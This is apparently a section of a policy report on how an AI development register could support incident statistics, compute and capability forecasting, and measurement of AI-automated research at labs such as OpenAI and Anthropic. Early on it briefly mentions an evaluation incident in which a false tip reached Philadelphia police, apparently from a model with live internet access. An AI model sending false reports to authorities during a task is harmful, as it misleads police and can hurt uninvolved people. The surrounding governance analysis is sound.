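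Companies will object that usage figures reveal how well their products are selling. The authority could keep the exact figures confidential and publish only rounded totals for the industry. Totals rounded to the nearest ten million hours would still be accurate enough to measure most trends, since errors in estimating the share of incidents detected are likely to be much larger than the rounding errors.

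Figures by level of access would also keep readers from misinterpreting the 2027 reports. After the false tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This should stop incidents of that kind and lower Anthropic's incident rate per agent-hour, even if its models behave as before. Readers could see the reason for the drop in a table showing that no evaluation runs had live access.

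## Forecasting AI progress from register data

A development register supplies a denominator for incident rates, and its entries also show how fast developers are scaling up their models. An authority could use those entries to estimate what developers will build next year.

Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early case for this kind of monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments should track AI continuously, as they track inflation and road traffic, and predicted that otherwise new systems would surprise officials and lead to hurried, imprecise laws. Most of their proposals concern products already on the market, but they also wanted governments to follow the inputs to AI research, such as computing, data and funding, because inputs can give earlier warning than test results. Language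 models trained with more computing tend to have more potential for both benefit and harm, so officials who know which developers are using the most computing have some idea of which ones will soon have highly capable models.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments study what any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to companies' internal information. Their proposal did not include a compulsory register. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, goes much further. It calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with particular attention to the automation of AI research, because a developer could otherwise train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

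### What outsiders have to estimate

| Quantity | What outsiders rely on now | What register entries could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of closed models | Estimates from hardware, cost or test scores | The developer's own figure, open to checks against cloud bills |
| Training runs begun but not released | Rumours and news of data centres | Start date and planned compute |
| Gap between internal and public models | Occasional statements by developers | Dates of first internal use and of release |
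| Share of AI research done by AI | Company reports with different definitions | The same measures from every developer |

Most public figures on training compute come from the research organisation Epoch AI. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute from those two figures. Otherwise it estimates compute from the number of chips, how long the training run lasted and the share of their full speed the chips probably reached, or by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Kumar and Manning call Epoch's database the most comprehensive public one they know of in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), but new models take some months to appear in it. There are no dependable figures for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

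Outside estimates of training compute can be very rough. Suppose outsiders know only that a developer used between 15,000 and 40,000 H100 chips for between 60 and 120 days. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the run took between 3 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so outsiders can't tell whether it crossed the American threshold of 10^26. Estimates of growth are even less certain. If compute actually grew fivefold in a year, and each year's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the apparent growth could be anything from 1.25-fold to 20-fold. Averaging over many models reduces this error, but there are few models at the frontier.

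Unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to see whether the company's progress was accelerating. Anthropic had already reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the figure at 1.9, partly because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still make a case that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

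A constant delay between internal use and release would do little harm to a forecast, because it shifts the trend later without changing its slope. A changing delay is worse because it distorts the slope. Suppose the compute used by the best internal model grows fivefold each year, and developers extend the delay from three months to nine over a year. The public would see only six months of growth that year, or about 2.2-fold, and might conclude that AI development had slowed. Officials who knew the dates of both internal use and release could correct for this.

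### Extrapolating the largest training run

Suppose the largest run in a register takes 10^26 operations one year and 5 × 10^26 the next. If growth is steady, the doubling time is:

- 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = about 5.2 months

A run of 10^27 operations is one more doubling, so a forecaster would expect it about 5.2 months later. If growth slowed to threefold a year, that doubling would take 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 7.6 months.

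Two entries are weak evidence of a growth rate, because the size of the largest run may jump when a developer opens a new cluster and then stay level for months. Officials can check the forecast against cluster entries. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^27 operations. A developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 320,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips. If no registered or planned cluster comes close to that size, the forecast of 5.2 months is too early. If a developer has filed advance notice of a run that large, officials can use the planned date instead of extrapolating.

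### How the choice of years changes the forecast

A forecaster with a longer series has to decide how far back to go, and the forecast can depend heavily on that choice. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is an example. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for this horizon, each fitted to a different period.

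The last column of the table gives the date when each trend, extended from Claude Opus 4.5, would reach a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, so reaching 160 hours would take a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
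| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | August 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The forecasts differ by 17 months even though all three use METR's data. A newer fit, charted by Poleg from METR's results file for 26 models, gives similar results for the two longer periods, with doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed the same version of the measure as current in August 2026.

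So far the fastest trend has predicted most accurately. It implies a horizon of 16 hours by mid-April 2026, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that spring. But one model is weak evidence, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR considered this result at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Measurement was already a problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for that model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

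The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time about as much as the choice of years. For the period since 2023, METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the new set gave 131. When METR changed the set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had measured how long people take for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

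Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too contrived for the trend to show much about AI's effect on real work, because a computer can score all of them automatically and few penalise mistakes. The doubling time on such tasks could therefore stay steady while AI improves more slowly at messier ones.

A forecaster can check a choice of years by hiding the most recent year of data, fitting the trend to the rest and seeing how well it predicts the hidden year. Even then, a short period is safer to rely on when there is an independent reason to think something changed at its start. Register data could supply that reason. If horizons began to double faster in the same year that training compute began to grow faster, the extra compute would be a plausible cause. If compute grew at the old rate, the forecaster would have to look for better methods or a fault in the test.

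### Why compute may not predict capability

A compute figure leaves out efficiency gains. If developers use five times as much compute each year and efficiency triples, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. Efficiency gains plausibly range from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so effective compute could grow 9-fold to 26-fold. A forecaster who knew the exact compute of every run would still be uncertain about effective compute by a factor of almost three after one year and more than eight after two.

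Developers also use computing after training. A model that reasons for an hour can solve problems that it would fail in a minute, and a hundred copies can divide up a task. None of this computing counts as training compute. Kumar and Manning assume that developers devote 40% of AI computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. On those assumptions, most computing goes to answering users, running experiments and other uses that would not appear in a list of training runs.

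A relationship fitted to older models may also no longer hold when training methods change, for example if developers shift computing from text prediction to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The scaling laws that Whittlestone and Clark cited describe how a language model gets better at predicting text as its developer adds computing, not when a model will be able to break into a company's network.

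Some developers will stay below the threshold, either because they need less computing power or because they want to avoid registering. American officials with a threshold of 10^26 operations could not see this in their own register, but the European Commission might, since developers must notify it of models above 10^25. If its files contained an unusual number of models just below 10^26, that would suggest developers were avoiding the American requirement.

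Compute data are better evidence of who can build a leading model, and when, than of what the model will do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls compute an imperfect proxy and recommends that the regulator eventually define frontier models by capability. Until then, officials could record each model's compute alongside its score on a fixed test, with a fixed budget for running it. If a model scored far higher than its compute predicted, that would suggest that training methods had improved and that forecasts based on compute were underestimating progress.

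### A forecast of the number of large models

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. They projected that total AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the size of the largest model and other uncertain assumptions.

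The table gives the median forecast of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

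The early figures fit the forecasts well. Epoch's database had 24 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, one more than the median forecast, and about 30 by mid-April 2025. If developers had kept releasing them at that pace, the total would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, which was the median forecast. Epoch also knew of two models above 10^26 in April, which was compatible with the forecast range of three to 11 by December.

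This is a weak test so far, because Kumar and Manning knew these counts when they published. Their intervals also contained every count they checked for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from those years. A real test needs a count for the end of 2025 or 2026, and outsiders cannot make a reliable one while the compute of leading closed models is unknown.

The European Commission could help by publishing the number of notifications it has received. That number would not match the forecast exactly, because the forecast includes models available only in China, which EU law would not cover, and leaves out modified versions of existing models, which it might cover. Epoch's database also lists only notable models, such as those with more than a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million, so the forecast is more likely to be too low than too high.

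Steady growth in compute would carry more developers over a fixed threshold every year, so a rising count does not by itself mean that progress is speeding up. Kumar and Manning also counted models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, and forecast a stable 14 to 16 new ones a year. An authority that registered only these models would have a manageable workload but few data points for measuring a trend.

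### How much AI research AI does

Developers increasingly use AI to write code, run experiments and check results for the next generation of AI. If this speeds up research, forecasts based on past growth will be too low. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that evidence about this use of AI depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies.

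OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the most detailed published figures. It reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and the code for running models, and agents succeeded at the rates above. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

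OpenAI's measures of use are also hard to compare over time. In September it counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In November it counted 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The first figure is per eight hours of work and the second is per calendar day, so readers can't tell whether use grew without knowing how long researchers worked. More activity also doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that the company's figures do not establish that science is advancing faster.

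AI's share of research depends heavily on how it is measured. Assuming each researcher worked an eight-hour day, agents supplied about 85% of the combined working time in October. But OpenAI's researchers credited people with almost all the central ideas behind its recent models. The exceptions came from some of those who trained GPT-6.2 Astra, who said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

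Anthropic's main figure measures the results of research rather than the work that went into it. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025, and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI.

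Others doubt that AI was the main cause. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A register with quarterly figures for training, experiments and agents would let officials check at least the claims about computing.

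Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more of its research. OpenAI's 46% is a share of tasks, while Anthropic's 1.9 compares the company's pace with its own past, and a company can double its pace and still be behind. Even similar indices show different rates of progress. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The gap may reflect faster progress, different models or only the different starting dates.

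Staff surveys are no substitute for register data. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

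### Towards a common measure

A common definition would have to specify the unit of work, the types of task, the period of comparison and the point at which work counts as autonomous. It would also have to specify who rates the work, since a company that rates its own agents can change its standards without anyone noticing.

ARI proposes that developers file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated research. The proposal is modeled on how American public companies report to investors. The filings would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time AI agents replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report what share of the agents'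 work a person had reviewed.

Computing use is easier to audit than opinions, but the share counted as autonomous still depends on the definition. Suppose a laboratory uses 5 units of computing to run research agents and 95 to run experiments, and the agents choose and launch half of those experiments. The autonomous share is 5% if only the agents' own computing counts, and 52.5% if the experiments they launched count too. A rule would have to choose one definition or, better, require both figures.

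Review rates need a similar check. A developer could report that a person had approved every output, but someone who approves 2,000 outputs in an eight-hour day spends only about 14 seconds on each. ARI therefore tests for meaningful oversight by checking whether the volume and speed of the work allow the supervisor to assess it.

Giving every company's models the same task avoids some of these problems. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget, including the cost of experiments, at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given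 up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons from zero to $3,300. The dollar figures allow comparison across companies, but one heavily optimised contest cannot represent a whole laboratory's research. Officials would need a set of such tasks, and would have to keep some secret so that developers could not train for them.

### Misleading figures and faster races

Some critics fear that figures on AI progress will mislead the officials who use them. Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with what happens inside companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmarks implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

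A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Agents would close it in about 15 months at METR's fastest rate and in 2.7 years at the slowest, so the gap alone would delay the forecasts without refuting them. Naam also makes the stronger claim that real-world performance is improving more slowly. His evidence covers one company from June to October 2026, which is a short period for fitting a trend. But he could make the argument only because OpenAI and Google had published internal data. He objects to extrapolating from benchmarks and wants companies to disclose more.

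Anthropic gave a different reason for secrecy when it removed evidence from METR's report, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. This is a fair concern about training methods and research results, because a rival that learns which technique worked can skip the experiments that failed. Even a growth figure alone could lead competitors and their investors to spend more to keep up.

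Confidential filing addresses much of this concern, because an authority can use a company's figures without showing them to its rivals. ARI proposes publishing only combined annual figures and summaries on safety and oversight. OpenAI would go further by legally requiring developers to publish indicators of research automation. Withholding official figures would also do little to ease competition between companies that already advertise their progress. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not measure AI, companies would fund measurements that suited their commercial interests.

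Confidentiality does less to prevent a race between governments. *The Closing Window* recommends that officials track progress abroad so that they can judge the risk, but officials who learn that another country is ahead may press their own developers to go faster. But they may also do this because of a rumour, and accurate figures would at least show them when the rumour was wrong.
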